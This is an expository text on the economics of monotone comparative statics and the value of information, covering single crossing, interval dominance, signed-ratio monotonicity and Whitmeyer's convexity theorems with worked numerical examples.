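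When the choice is a single number, every payoff is quasisupermodular, so the analyst only has to check single crossing. This requires verifying the sign of the gain for each pair of choices and each pair of parameter values. That is usually harder than finding the sign of one cross-derivative, so many people first look for a rescaling with increasing differences.

### What an added cost does

Adding a cost can destroy single crossing, as in the previous section's example with two choices. If the higher choice yields 2 more than the lower one at a low parameter and 1 more at a high parameter, an added cost of 1.5 for the higher choice changes these gains to 0.5 and −0.5, so the best choice falls as the parameter rises.

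Quasisupermodularity can also fail once costs are subtracted. In the example with payoffs 0, 3, 3 and 4, suppose raising each component costs 2. The net payoffs are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, so raising one component increases the net payoff only if the other stays low.

Single crossing therefore suits an analyst who can test it on the whole objective, net of costs. An analyst who does not know the costs needs increasing differences, as the previous section showed.

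When signals are free, the weaker condition rules out almost nothing. Every decision-maker then weakly prefers a more informative signal, so her gain from it is never negative, before or after any change in her payoffs. The weak part of single crossing therefore holds automatically. In the guessing example, moving to the better signal had a positive value under both the old and the new payoffs, so both parts of single crossing hold. Yet at a price of 0.17, the decision-maker stopped buying that signal when her payoffs changed.

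### When sums keep single crossing

Someone who acts without knowing the state maximises an expected payoff, which is a weighted sum of her payoffs in the different states. If each of these payoffs has increasing differences, so does the sum, but single crossing in every state does not guarantee single crossing of the sum. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, give the example of the gains sin t + 2 and −2. The first is always positive and the second always negative, so both satisfy single crossing, but their sum is sin t, which changes sign repeatedly.

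Their paper finds exactly when this cannot happen. Let Δ₁(t) and Δ₂(t) be the gains from the higher choice in two states, each with single crossing. The two gains satisfy *signed-ratio monotonicity* if, wherever Δ₁(t) > 0 > Δ₂(t), the ratio

−Δ₂(t)/Δ₁(t)

does not increase when t rises, and the same holds with the states swapped. Every weighted sum of the two gains with non-negative weights has single crossing if and only if this condition holds.

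The ratio is the smallest weight on the first state at which the higher choice is worth making, when the second state has weight 1. If the ratio is 0.5 at t and 0.8 at t′, a decision-maker who puts a weight of 0.6 on the first state prefers the higher choice at t and the lower one at t′. If the ratio never increases, any weight large enough to justify the higher choice at t is also large enough at t′.

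Increasing differences is sufficient but not necessary for every weighted sum of gains to have single crossing. Quah and Strulovici consider the gains t² + 1 and t³. The first falls from 5 to 2 as t goes from −2 to −1, so it violates increasing differences. But the ratio −t³/(t² + 1) also falls over that range, from 1.6 to 0.5, and keeps falling until t = 0. From then on, neither gain is negative. Every weighted sum of the two gains therefore has single crossing.

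The result gives another way to show that increasing differences are needed when costs are unknown. A fixed cost k on the higher choice adds a constant gain of −k. Where the original gain Δ is positive, the ratio k/Δ(t) must not rise with t, so Δ must not fall. A fixed subsidy adds a constant gain of +k, and likewise Δ must not fall where it is negative. Single crossing prevents Δ from falling below zero once it has reached zero. An analyst who wants single crossing to survive every fixed cost and subsidy therefore needs increasing differences.

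With more than two states, the analyst has to check every pair, not just adjacent ones. The gain e⁻ᵗ is compatible with t² + 1, since both are always positive, but it is not compatible with t³, because the ratio −t³/e⁻ᵗ rises from about 0.84 at t = −5 to about 1.34 at t = −3. Choi and Smith (2017) show that the condition is equivalent to total positivity of order two, a property Samuel Karlin had studied decades earlier.

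Quah and Strulovici apply their result to a firm that chooses its output before it knows demand. A fall in marginal cost makes extra output more profitable at every level of demand, so a firm that maximises expected profit produces more. But if the firm cares about risk and maximises the expected utility of profit instead, its utility gains from extra output can shrink when costs fall, because extra money may matter less to a richer firm. Quah and Strulovici show that output still rises if the firm's absolute risk aversion declines as it gets richer and demand meets three conditions. The price must fall as output rises, it must be higher when demand is strong, and extra output must lower it by a smaller percentage when demand is strong.

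Signed-ratio monotonicity is closely related to a comparison of attitudes to risk. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever she prefers a sure outcome to a gamble, the other does too. Let the utilities of a bad, a middling and a good outcome be 0, 5 and 10 for Ann, and 0, 7 and 10 for Beth. Ann prefers the sure middling outcome to a gamble between the other two if the chance of the good one is below 50%. Beth, who is more risk-averse, prefers it if that chance is below 70%. The middling outcome's gain over the bad one is 5 for Ann and 7 for Beth, and its loss relative to the good one is 5 and 3. The ratio of loss to gain therefore falls from 1 for Ann to 3/7 for Beth, as signed-ratio monotonicity requires.

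Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, prove the general result that preferences become more risk-averse as the parameter rises exactly when two conditions hold. The gain from any outcome over any other must satisfy single crossing, and for each sure outcome, its gains over the alternatives must satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. The equivalence holds because the advantage of a sure outcome over a gamble is a weighted average of its advantages over the gamble's possible results. The equivalence also gives the analyst a more familiar test, since John Pratt's theorem shows that one person is less risk-averse than another exactly when her utility is an increasing convex transformation of the other's.

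Single crossing is much more demanding if the choices themselves are gambles and the analyst wants to compare every pair of them. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, ask when the difference in expected utility between any two gambles changes sign at most once as a person's type θ rises. The utility of outcome a must then have the form

g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + c(θ),

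where f₁ and f₂ have single crossing in either direction and satisfy a further condition on their ratio. If people dislike outcomes far from their ideal point θ and the loss is a power of the distance, only the squared distance qualifies. A signal is also a gamble, over posteriors, but all signals have the same average posterior. Kartik and colleagues derive a separate version of their condition for such restricted comparisons.

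### Interval dominance

Single crossing is necessary if the choice must rise on every feasible set, including sets of two isolated points. But many decision-makers can choose anything within a range, and *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009) offers a weaker condition for them.

Let f be the payoff before a change and g the payoff after it, both functions of a single number. The payoff g dominates f in the *interval dominance order* if the two parts of single crossing hold for every pair x′ < x″ such that x″ is at least as good under f as everything between x′ and x″. They need not hold for other pairs.

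The proof does not use those other pairs. Suppose x″ is optimal under f, x′ is optimal under g, and x″ is larger than x′. If the feasible set is an interval, it contains every point between x′ and x″, so x″ is at least as good as each of them under f. The condition therefore covers this pair, and the usual argument shows that both choices are optimal under both payoffs. So the optimal choices from every interval rise in the strong set order. The converse also holds if g has a best choice on every closed interval.

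Quah and Strulovici illustrate the difference with a firm that chooses the capacity of a plant. The firm sells its product at a price of 1 and can sell no more than the demand. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 0.2, and producing each unit of output costs a further 0.2 when demand is 10 and 0.7 when demand is 20.

| Capacity | Profit when demand is 10 | Profit when demand is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
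| 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 |

If the firm knows demand in advance and can build any capacity, it builds 10 when demand is 10 and 20 when demand is 20. Single crossing fails because a capacity of 30 beats 3 at low demand but loses to it at high demand. If only 3 and 30 were available, higher demand would lead the firm to build the smaller plant. Interval dominance still holds because it covers a pair of capacities only if the larger is at least as good as every capacity between them at low demand. This excludes 3 and 30, since 10 is better than 30 when demand is 10. In every pair it covers, both capacities are at or below 10, and in that range more capacity is better at either level of demand.

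Checking all the relevant pairs directly would require knowing the shape of f in detail. If the payoffs are differentiable, it is enough to find a positive function α(x) that never falls as x rises, with

g′(x) ≥ α(x)f′(x).

This implies single crossing when α is constant. A rising α magnifies later gains and losses more than earlier ones, and single crossing can then fail.

This test applies to decisions about when to stop a project. A lower discount rate multiplies the present value of later cash flows by a larger factor, so α rises with time. Quah and Strulovici conclude that a lower discount rate never makes the best stopping time earlier, even if the cash flow changes sign many times. Suppose a mine earns 10 at the end of its first year and loses 11 at the end of its second. Running it for both years is worth about 0.69 at a discount rate of 20% and about −0.45 at 5%. An owner with a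 5% rate would therefore refuse a two-year commitment that an owner with a 20% rate would accept. But if they can stop at any time, both stop after the first year.

Interval dominance does not generally survive an added cost either. An earlier version of the paper by Quah and Strulovici gives an intermediate condition for costs that rise with the choice. For the same pairs of choices that interval dominance covers, the gain from moving to the higher choice must be at least as large after the change in payoffs as before it. Subtracting any increasing cost then preserves the condition. This can be much easier to satisfy than increasing differences, which covers all pairs. But the two conditions coincide when someone chooses among signals that can all be ranked by informativeness. Before costs, a more informative signal is at least as good as every less informative one, so the intermediate condition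 also covers every pair.

Quah and Strulovici's definition also extends to choices that are only partially ordered, and Curello and Sinander use such an extension in their work on signals.

### A payoff between the two being compared

Amir and Rietzke weaken the other half of the Monotonicity Theorem. The previous section described the version of their result in which a supermodular payoff lies between the payoff f₀ before a change and the payoff f₁ after it. The general version uses the ordinal counterparts of those conditions. If there is a quasisupermodular payoff h such that single crossing holds from f₀ to h and from h to f₁, then the optimal choices under f₁ are at least as high, in the strong set order, as those under f₀. Neither f₀ nor f₁ has to be quasisupermodular.

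They apply this to a polluting firm that chooses its output q and its spending on research a. Its profit without any policy is π(q, a), which is quasisupermodular. A government might tax its emissions, which rise with output, or it might subsidise its research. With a tax τ and a subsidy σ, the three payoffs are

f₀ = π − τ, h = π, f₁ = π + σ.

Suppose moving to a higher combination of output and research raises the firm's profit after tax. The move does not lower the tax bill, so it must also raise profit before tax. It does not lower the subsidy either, so it also raises profit including the subsidy. Single crossing therefore holds from f₀ to h and from h to f₁, and the firm's output and research are at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax.

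To see why the ordinal version is useful, suppose output and research can each be low or high, and profits without a policy are the payoffs 0, 3, 3 and 4 used earlier.

| Output and research | Tax of 2 on high output | No policy | Subsidy of 1 for high research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High output, low research | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Low output, high research | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both high | 2 | 4 | 5 |

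Under the tax, raising output gains 1 if research is low and loses 1 if research is high. The taxed payoff is therefore not quasisupermodular, and the Monotonicity Theorem does not apply to it. The middle column still lets us compare the firm's choices, which are low output and high research under the tax, and high output and high research under the subsidy. No supermodular payoff could replace the one in the middle column. Raising research from low to high gains at least 3 under the tax when output is low, and no more than 2 under the subsidy when output is high. Any payoff with gains between those of the tax and the subsidy would therefore make raising research more valuable at low output than at high output, which supermodularity rules out.

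Research may also reduce emissions, so more research can lower the tax bill, and the argument above then fails. Amir and Rietzke handle this case by assuming that π is supermodular, that the tax rises with output, and that extra research brings in at least as much subsidy as it saves in tax. Every upward step then gains at least as much under the subsidy as under the tax. The subsidised payoff can serve as h because π is supermodular and the subsidy depends on research alone, which makes their sum supermodular.

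The two payoffs can belong to different decision-makers. Amir and Rietzke compare a monopolist selling several products with a planner who maximises total welfare. Selling more of a product lowers its price, which reduces the monopolist's revenue from the units it already sells. If this loss outweighs any gain from higher prices for its other products, the marginal profit from each product is no greater than the marginal welfare. If welfare is also supermodular in the quantities, the monopolist produces no more of any product than the planner, in the strong set order.

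Marginal payoffs like these are often easy to compare, so the main difficulty is finding a suitable h. An analyst can first try the two payoffs themselves, since either will work if it is quasisupermodular, and then the payoff without either policy. If none of these works, the analyst can use an exact test that doesn't require h. The test is that f₁(x ∨ x′) ≥ f₁(x′) whenever f₀(x) ≥ f₀(x ∧ x′), and that the same implication holds with strict inequalities. Amir and Rietzke prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the optimal choices to be higher under f₁ whenever the feasible set stays the same or rises, but checking it requires going through every pair of choices.

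## Reading a payoff change as an added convex function

The payoff from a signal is the expectation of one function of beliefs, minus a cost, so the analyst can test for increasing differences by looking at how the change in payoffs alters that function. This avoids comparing every pair of signals, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many signals even with only two states.

The decision-maker chooses a signal, described by the distribution F of posteriors it produces, and a more informative signal counts as a higher choice. A change in her payoffs replaces her value function V with a new one, V̂. Let ψ = V̂ − V be the difference between them at each belief, and let the parameter t go from 0 under the old payoffs to 1 under the new ones. If the signal costs her C(F), her payoff is

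W(F, t) = E_F[V + tψ] − C(F),

where E_F is the expectation over the posteriors in F.

For t between 0 and 1, V + tψ = (1 − t)V + tV̂ is her expected payoff if the new payoffs apply with probability t, whatever the state, and she learns whether they apply before she acts.

### Why the added function must be convex

Let G be a more informative signal than F. The gain from moving from F to G is

W(G, t) − W(F, t) = (E_G[V] − E_F[V]) + t(E_G[ψ] − E_F[ψ]) − (C(G) − C(F)).

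Only the middle term depends on t. Moving t from 0 to 1 therefore changes the gain by

E_G[ψ] − E_F[ψ].

Increasing differences holds if this is at least zero for every pair in which G is more informative than F. A convex ψ always meets this condition, because a more informative signal gives every convex function at least as high an expectation.

Now suppose ψ is not convex. Then there are two beliefs p′ and p″, and a mixture of them p = λp′ + (1 − λ)p″, at which

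ψ(p) > λψ(p′) + (1 − λ)ψ(p″).

Consider a decision-maker whose prior is p. Let F be no evidence at all, and let G be a signal that moves her to p′ with probability λ and to p″ otherwise. Such a signal exists because the two posteriors average to the prior. G is more informative than F, but the expectation of ψ is lower under G, so the step from F to G is worth less to her after the change. This proves both directions of the following result:

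For every prior and every switch to a more informative signal, the switch is worth at least as much after a payoff change as before if and only if the change adds a convex function of beliefs to the value function.

The second half of the proof uses only signals with two possible results, and compares them only with having no evidence. So if an analyst shows that the payoff change doesn't lower the value of any two-result signal at any prior, then the change also doesn't lower the value of replacing any signal with a more informative one, however many results the signals have.

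With two states and finitely many actions, one can check convexity on a graph. Each value function is made of straight segments that meet at bends, where the best action changes. The difference ψ is convex exactly when, at every belief where the old value function V bends, the slope of the new one, V̂, rises by at least as much as the slope of V. V̂ may also bend at other beliefs.

### Doubling every prize, or only one

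In the guessing problem with its even prior, doubling the prize for a correct guess turns V(p) = max(p, 1 − p) into 2V. The added function ψ is V itself, which is convex. A signal of accuracy 0.75 is now worth 0.5 instead of 0.25, and one of accuracy 0.9 is worth 0.8 instead of 0.4. Moving from the weaker signal to the stronger one is therefore worth 0.30 instead of 0.15. If she has the weaker signal for free and can buy the stronger one for 0.2, she buys it only after the prize doubles.

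Suppose instead that only the prize for correctly guessing A doubles. The new value function is max(2p, 1 − p), which bends at 1/3 and is straight at 1/2, where the old one bends. So ψ is not convex, and the larger prize does not make every signal more valuable. Following the proof, we can test this with the signal of accuracy 0.75, which splits the even prior into posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4.

| Belief that the state is A | Old V | New V̂ | ψ |
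|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The average of ψ at the two posteriors is 0.375, 0.125 less than ψ at the prior. The signal's value falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.125. Without the signal, she now guesses A and expects a payoff of 1, and switching away from A after reading "b" gains her less than before.

At other priors, the same change can make evidence more valuable. For someone who initially gives A a probability of 1/3, it raises the value of learning the state for certain from 1/3 to 2/3. A larger prize for one guess therefore doesn't always change the value of evidence in the same direction.

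### What the cost of a signal may depend on

The cost C(F) dropped out of the derivation because it is the same before and after the change in payoffs. Whitmeyer points out that we therefore don't need assumptions about the form of the cost, and that a more informative signal need not even cost more. For example, a modern scan might be both cheaper and more informative than an older one. The only requirement is that the decision-maker subtracts the cost from her payoff.

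The cost of delay does not fit this description. Suppose the signal of accuracy 0.9 arrives late enough to reduce the present value of any prize by a fifth. In the guessing problem, she then expects 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from the slow signal and 0.75 from the faster one of accuracy 0.75. Switching to the slow signal loses her 0.03, or 0.06 if the stakes double. If someone paid her 0.05 to switch, she would accept under the old stakes and refuse under the new ones. Doubling the stakes adds a convex function to V, but it also doubles the cost of waiting.

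A similar problem arises if she is risk-averse and pays for signals out of the same wealth that her decision affects. The price then changes how much she cares about each further gain or loss, so it does not cancel.

The derivation also doesn't require V to be convex. Curello and Sinander make the same argument for someone who decides what evidence others will see, and whose interim payoff u need not be convex in the resulting belief. Suppose a seller earns 1 if a buyer is at least 50% sure that a product is good, and 0 otherwise. At an even prior, revealing the quality lowers the seller's expected earnings from 1 to 0.5. Now add the convex function max(0, 2p − 1), perhaps because convinced buyers recommend the product to others. Revealing the quality then leaves expected earnings unchanged at 1. The gain from revealing it has risen from −0.5 to 0, as the derivation implies, although the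 seller still has no strict incentive to reveal anything.

### Whitmeyer's theorem

The doctor's example in Whitmeyer's paper rests on a theorem that connects convexity to two other ways of describing a greater demand for information.

> **Whitmeyer's Theorem 3.1.** Suppose a change in payoffs replaces the value function V with V̂. These statements are equivalent:
>
> 1. V̂ − V is convex.
> 2. For every prior and every cost function in a standard family, the change does not lead to less information acquisition.
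> 3. Every signal is worth at least as much as before, at every prior.

The standard family of costs is uniformly posterior-separable, meaning that each cost has the form C(F) = E_F[c] − c(prior), where c is a strictly convex function of beliefs.

The third statement concerns only the value of having a signal rather than none, yet it is equivalent to the convexity of V̂ − V and therefore to a greater value for every move to a more informative signal. Someone who moves from F to a more informative signal G in effect first reaches one of F's posteriors, q, and then receives further evidence that splits q into further beliefs. The incremental value of G over F is therefore the average, across F's posteriors, of what that further evidence is worth to someone whose prior is q. If every signal has gained value at every prior, each term in this average has risen or stayed the same, and so has the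 average.

*Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) describes a signal only by its posteriors, which makes it natural to consider all priors at once. Any distribution of beliefs then counts as a signal, and its average is the prior. The third statement now requires that, for every distribution of beliefs, the expectation of ψ be at least ψ of the average belief. This is Jensen's inequality, which holds for every distribution exactly when ψ is convex.

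The second statement follows from the first because increasing differences rules out a strictly lower choice under any cost. To show that it also implies the first, one could use the general two-point construction, which penalises all but two choices heavily enough to make them irrelevant. But a critic might object that no real cost looks like that. Whitmeyer shows that a cost from the standard family is enough, by setting

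c = V̂ + ερ,

where ρ is any strictly convex function and ε is a small positive number. Under the new payoffs, V̂ − c = −ερ is strictly concave, so any evidence costs more than it is worth, and the decision-maker acquires none at any prior. Under the old payoffs, V − c = −ψ − ερ. If ψ is not convex, some split of some prior raises the expectation of −ψ, and it still raises the expectation of −ψ − ερ if ε is small enough. At that prior she acquires some evidence before the change and none after it.

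In the case where only the prize for guessing A doubles, let ρ = p² and ε = 1, so that c = max(2p, 1 − p) + p². At the even prior, the signal of accuracy 0.75 costs 0.1875, of which 0.125 comes from the first term and 0.0625 from the second. Before the change the signal was worth 0.25, so buying it was better than having no evidence. After the change it is worth 0.125, and she buys neither it nor any other signal.

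Whitmeyer relates the necessity of convexity to classical results in comparative statics, including one by Milgrom and Shannon. A footnote quotes an anonymous referee as saying that a convex addition to the payoff is "precisely what an 'increasing-differences' shift means" for this kind of choice. The theorem's main conclusions therefore follow from Blackwell's criterion and the general results on increasing differences, without any special theory, once the choice is a signal, ordered by informativeness, and the payoff is the expectation of V less a cost.

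### Earlier forms of the result

Economists already knew much of this when Whitmeyer's paper appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026, and Whitmeyer describes the theorem as a modest contribution at best. De Lara traces the equivalence between convexity and a greater value for every signal to a proposition published more than forty years earlier, and suspects it may have been common knowledge among economists.

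That proposition is in Jones and Ostroy's *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984). They studied why people hold liquid assets or delay irreversible investments, and related the value of keeping options open to the amount of information someone expects to receive. The interaction is the same, but the degree of flexibility is now the choice and the signal is the parameter.

In 1980, Larry Epstein studied decisions in which someone takes an action a, sees a signal, and then takes a second action b. Let j(a, p) be the highest expected payoff she can still get at posterior p after choosing a. Epstein's condition is that the derivative of j with respect to a is convex in p. *Option Value and Flexibility* credits Jones and Ostroy with extending it to problems where that derivative does not exist. If the first choice is between separate options, such as waiting or committing, the natural counterpart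 is that j for the higher option minus j for the lower one is convex in p. The higher option then gains at least as much from a more informative signal as the lower one.

In the guessing problem, suppose the decision-maker can commit to guessing A today and receive a bonus of 0.2, or wait for a signal and then guess as she likes. Waiting exceeds committing by

max(p, 1 − p) − (p + 0.2) = max(0, 1 − 2p) − 0.2,

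which is convex. Committing pays 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on average at the even prior, whatever signal she expects. Waiting pays 0.6 if the signal's accuracy is 0.6, and 0.75 if its accuracy is 0.75. She therefore commits when she expects the weaker signal and waits when she expects the stronger one.

According to Curello and Sinander, Jewitt (1986) found in *A note on comparative statics and stochastic dominance* that if informativeness ranks every pair of available distributions, adding a convex function to the payoff makes the best choice more informative. A laboratory that offers one test at several levels of accuracy provides such a set of distributions. Choosing from such a set is effectively choosing a single number, so the simplest proof of monotone comparative statics applies.

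Later precursors came from research on costly information acquisition, where the cost is often attention or effort. Whitmeyer credits Christopher Chambers, Ce Liu and John Rehbeck with the step from the theorem's first statement to its second. Their paper *Costly Information Acquisition* (2020) is about what choice data can reveal when a decision maker subtracts the cost of information from her payoff. Their Proposition 2 rules out a less informative choice when the gross return from information has risen in the sense that V̂ − V is convex. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, and Nathan Yoder, in a 2022 paper on contracts for researchers with different abilities to acquire information, proved stronger results about which posteriors the decision maker can then choose. Denti (2022) and Chambers et al. (2020) also noted, without proof, that the first and third statements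 are equivalent.

Whitmeyer adds a proof that all three statements are equivalent and, more importantly, an account of which changes to a decision problem make the difference convex.

### When the prior is known

The theorem covers every prior, but an analyst may know the relevant one. Hospital records, for example, may show what share of injured hands are broken. Some changes that fail the theorem's test still raise the value of every signal at that prior, because signals lose value only at other priors.

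At a known prior μ, no signal loses value if E_F[ψ] ≥ ψ(μ) for every F whose posteriors average to μ. Whitmeyer characterises this with a condition called *shift-majorization*. The new value function V̂ shift-majorizes V if there is a linear function of beliefs ℓ, possibly with a constant term, such that

V̂(μ) + ℓ(μ) = V(μ), and V̂(p) + ℓ(p) ≥ V(p) at every belief p.

With two states, this means that a straight line, −ℓ, touches the graph of ψ at the prior and never rises above it.

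> **Whitmeyer's Theorem 5.3.** At a given prior, every signal is worth at least as much as before exactly when V̂ shift-majorizes V.

One direction takes a single line of algebra. Since posteriors average to the prior, the expectation of any linear function is its value at the prior, so

E_F[ψ] ≥ E_F[−ℓ] = −ℓ(μ) = ψ(μ).

For the other direction, suppose no signal loses value. Take the highest convex function that never exceeds ψ. Its value at the prior μ is the lowest average of ψ that splitting the prior can produce. No split brings the average below ψ(μ), so the convex function equals ψ at μ. At any belief that gives every state positive probability, a convex function has a supporting line, which touches the function at that belief and never rises above it. The supporting line at the prior therefore also touches ψ there and never rises above ψ, so it is the required ℓ. With more than two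 states, a flat surface replaces the line.

The function ℓ is included because adding a linear function of beliefs doesn't change the value of a signal. If an insurer pays someone a bonus of 1 whenever the state is A, whatever she does, her value function rises by p at every belief p. Her expected bonus is the same with any signal or none, so the bonus doesn't change any signal's value.

The test is usually easy to apply. If both value functions are smooth at the prior, the line can only be the tangent to ψ there, so it is enough to check that ψ never falls below that tangent. In the earlier example, which removed the certain payment of 1.6 and halved the prize for a correct guess, ψ was lowest at the even prior, where it equaled −1.1. The horizontal line at −1.1 passes the test, so every signal gained value at that prior even though ψ was not convex.

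Convexity requires a supporting line at every prior, whereas shift-majorization requires one only at the prior that applies.

### Every signal gains, but a step loses

In that example, the certain payment disappeared and the prize changed. The same thing can happen when a decision-maker merely gains an option. Suppose she is equally unsure between states A and B and can do nothing for 0, bet on A or bet on B. Either bet pays 1 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. At a probability p of A, her value function is

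V(p) = max(0, 3p − 2, 1 − 3p).

She bets on A only if p is above 2/3, and on B only if p is below 1/3. Now suppose she can also make a smaller bet on A, which pays 0.6 in state A and loses 0.9 in state B. Its expected payoff is 0.6p − 0.9(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.9, and it is her best option when p is between 0.6 and 11/15, about 0.73.

The added function ψ is zero outside that range. Inside it, ψ rises linearly to 0.1 at p = 2/3, then falls linearly back to zero. Since ψ is never negative and equals zero at the even prior, the horizontal line at zero passes the test, and no signal loses value for her. But ψ is not convex, because V has a kink at 2/3, where the larger bet on A used to become worthwhile, while V̂ is straight there.

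A weak signal leaves her with a posterior of 1/3 or 2/3, while full revelation tells her the state. Under the old payoffs, the weak signal is worth nothing because doing nothing is still one of her best options at either posterior. Under the new payoffs, she makes the smaller bet at 2/3 and expects 0.1 from it. She reaches that posterior half the time, so the weak signal is worth 0.05. Full revelation is worth 1 under both sets of payoffs.

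| Payoffs | Value of posteriors 1/3 and 2/3 | Value of full revelation | Incremental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the smaller bet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With the smaller bet | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |

The incremental value falls even though neither signal has lost value. If the weak signal is free and full revelation costs 0.97, then without the smaller bet she nets 0.03 from full revelation and buys it. With the smaller bet, she still nets 0.03 from full revelation but gets 0.05 from the weak signal, so she switches to the weak one and ends up better off but less informed.

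The loss arises when the weak signal moves her to 2/3. Once she has seen that signal, she is in the position of someone whose prior is 1/3 or 2/3. At 1/3, learning the state is worth 1 under either set of payoffs. At 2/3, it was worth 1 and is now worth 0.9, because she already expects 0.1 from the smaller bet. The average of 1 and 0.9 is 0.95. So although the change makes no signal less valuable at her own prior, it makes learning the state less valuable at a prior that the weak signal can bring her to.

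Such a signal is always available, so knowing the prior does not relax the requirement for steps:

Whitmeyer's Corollary 5.7 applies at any given prior that gives every state a positive probability. After the payoff change, every move to a more informative signal is worth at least as much as before if and only if V̂ − V is convex.

To prove that convexity is necessary, suppose that splitting some belief q into q′ and q″ lowers the expectation of ψ. If q is the prior, the change in payoffs lowers the value of this split over no information. Otherwise, choose a belief r on the opposite side of the prior from q, and let F be a signal with posteriors q and r. Let G be the signal that reports the result of F and, if the posterior is q, splits it into q′ and q″. The two signals differ only at q, so the change in payoffs lowers the incremental value of G over F by the probability of q times the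 fall in the expectation of ψ.

An analyst who knows the prior but nothing about signal costs must therefore still check convexity over all beliefs. If ψ fails the test anywhere, some step to a more informative signal loses value at the known prior, and some pair of prices makes the decision-maker switch to the less informative signal. Restricting costs to the uniformly posterior-separable family does not restore the equivalence between statements 2 and 3 at a fixed prior either. Whitmeyer proves that if no cost in the family leads to less information acquisition, then V̂ shift-majorizes V. The converse fails. Whitmeyer draws a case in which two added actions make every signal at least as valuable as before at an even prior, yet the decision-maker acquires strictly less information under a cost from that family.

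## Checking a given change to the decision problem

The question of whether a policy makes evidence more valuable usually starts with a change in the decision, such as a larger bonus, a new treatment or a banned option. In each case, the test is whether the new value function minus the old one, ψ = V̂ − V, is convex. For several common changes, whether ψ is convex doesn't depend on the details, so it doesn't have to be calculated each time.

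### Raising the stakes

Suppose a change multiplies every payoff by a positive number k and adds a constant s. The same actions remain best at each belief, so V̂ = kV + s and

ψ = (k − 1)V + s.

Since V is convex, ψ is convex if k is at least 1. If k is below 1, ψ is convex only if V is linear, in which case no signal had any value before the change. Whitmeyer concludes that such a change makes information more valuable exactly when k ≥ 1. A contract that absorbs a fifth of every gain and loss has k = 0.8, so in the guessing problem it lowers the value of the signal with accuracy 0.75 from 0.25 to 0.20.

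Repeating a decision also raises the stakes. If the decision-maker makes the same guess three times about the same state, and discounts each round by 10% relative to the one before, then k = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A signal of accuracy 0.75 that she sees before the first round is worth about 0.68, assuming she learns nothing between rounds. If the first outcome revealed the state, the later rounds would add nothing to the signal's value.

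Less obviously, a loss of wealth can act like higher stakes. Suppose she has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that her attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich she is. If her wealth is w and her action brings in f, her utility is

−exp(−α(f + w)) = exp(−αw) × (−exp(−αf)),

where α > 0 measures her risk aversion. A fall in wealth from w to ŵ multiplies every payoff by k = exp(α(w − ŵ)), which is greater than 1. With α = 0.01 per euro, losing 70 euros roughly doubles all her utility differences. Making her wealth riskier has the same effect, provided that the risk is independent of the state and leaves her average wealth unchanged. The factor exp(−αw) is convex in w, so spreading w out raises its expectation.

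These gains are in units of utility. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give separate formulas for the value of information in utility and in money, and here the two behave differently. Let m be the most she would pay for a signal F. Paying m multiplies her utility by exp(αm), so m solves

exp(αm) × E_F[V] = V(prior).

Multiplying V by k changes both sides equally, so m stays the same. After losing money, she will therefore not pay more for a report, but she will put more effort into finding things out if that effort is subtracted separately from her utility.

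### Adding one action

With finitely many actions, we can divide the set of beliefs into regions, one for each action that is strictly best at some belief. An action's region contains the beliefs at which no other action does better. V is linear within each region and bends at the borders. In the guessing problem, one region runs from 0 to 1/2 and the other from 1/2 to 1. With three states, the beliefs form a triangle with a corner for each state, and the regions are polygons.

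In Whitmeyer's example of the injured hand, the doctor's triangle of beliefs initially has two regions, one near the "sprain" corner where doing nothing is optimal and one where the cast is optimal. Adding surgery changes the optimal action only at beliefs where the cast was optimal. Adding the exercises changes it at beliefs on both sides of the border between the two regions.

Whitmeyer calls a new action *refining* if it is strictly best at some belief and all the beliefs at which it is at least as good as every old action lie in the same old region. Surgery meets this definition, unlike the exercises.

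> **Whitmeyer's Theorem 4.1.** Suppose a decision-maker with finitely many actions gains a new action that is strictly best at some belief. Then every signal is worth at least as much as before, at every prior, if and only if the new action is refining.

To prove that a refining action is enough, let n be the new action and a the old action whose region it enters. Write ℓₙ and ℓₐ for their expected payoffs, which are linear in beliefs. The new action raises V only where it beats every old action, so ψ = max(0, ℓₙ − V). Inside a's region V equals ℓₐ, and therefore

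ψ = max(0, ℓₙ − ℓₐ).

The right-hand side is convex because it is the maximum of two linear functions. We still have to show that the formula holds outside a's region, where ψ is zero. This requires that n never beat a there. De Lara observes that Whitmeyer does not list this as a condition, and doubts that it follows from refinement.

A refining action n cannot beat a at any belief outside a's region. Suppose it did at some belief q, and consider the straight line to q from a belief at which n is strictly best. Since n beats a at both ends, it beats a all along the line. At the point where the line leaves a's region, a is still as good as any other old action, so n beats all of them there and, by continuity, just beyond that point. Then n would be best at some beliefs outside a's region, which contradicts the assumption that it is refining.

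For the converse, suppose n is not refining. Then n is now optimal at two beliefs that had no optimal action in common before. Take a prior between them and a signal that moves the decision-maker to one or the other. Before the change, the signal had positive value because no single action was optimal after both results. Now n is optimal after both results and at the prior, so the signal is worth nothing.

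The guessing problem with its even prior shows both cases. If the decision-maker can take 0.7 for certain instead of guessing, she does so whenever the probability p of A is between 0.3 and 0.7. This range covers part of each old region, so the sure payoff is not refining. If the new option is instead a bold bet on A, which pays 1.2 if the state is A and loses 0.8 if it is B, its expected payoff is 2p − 0.8. This exceeds p, the expected payoff from guessing A, only when p is above 0.8. She would otherwise have guessed A at all those beliefs, so the bold bet is refining.

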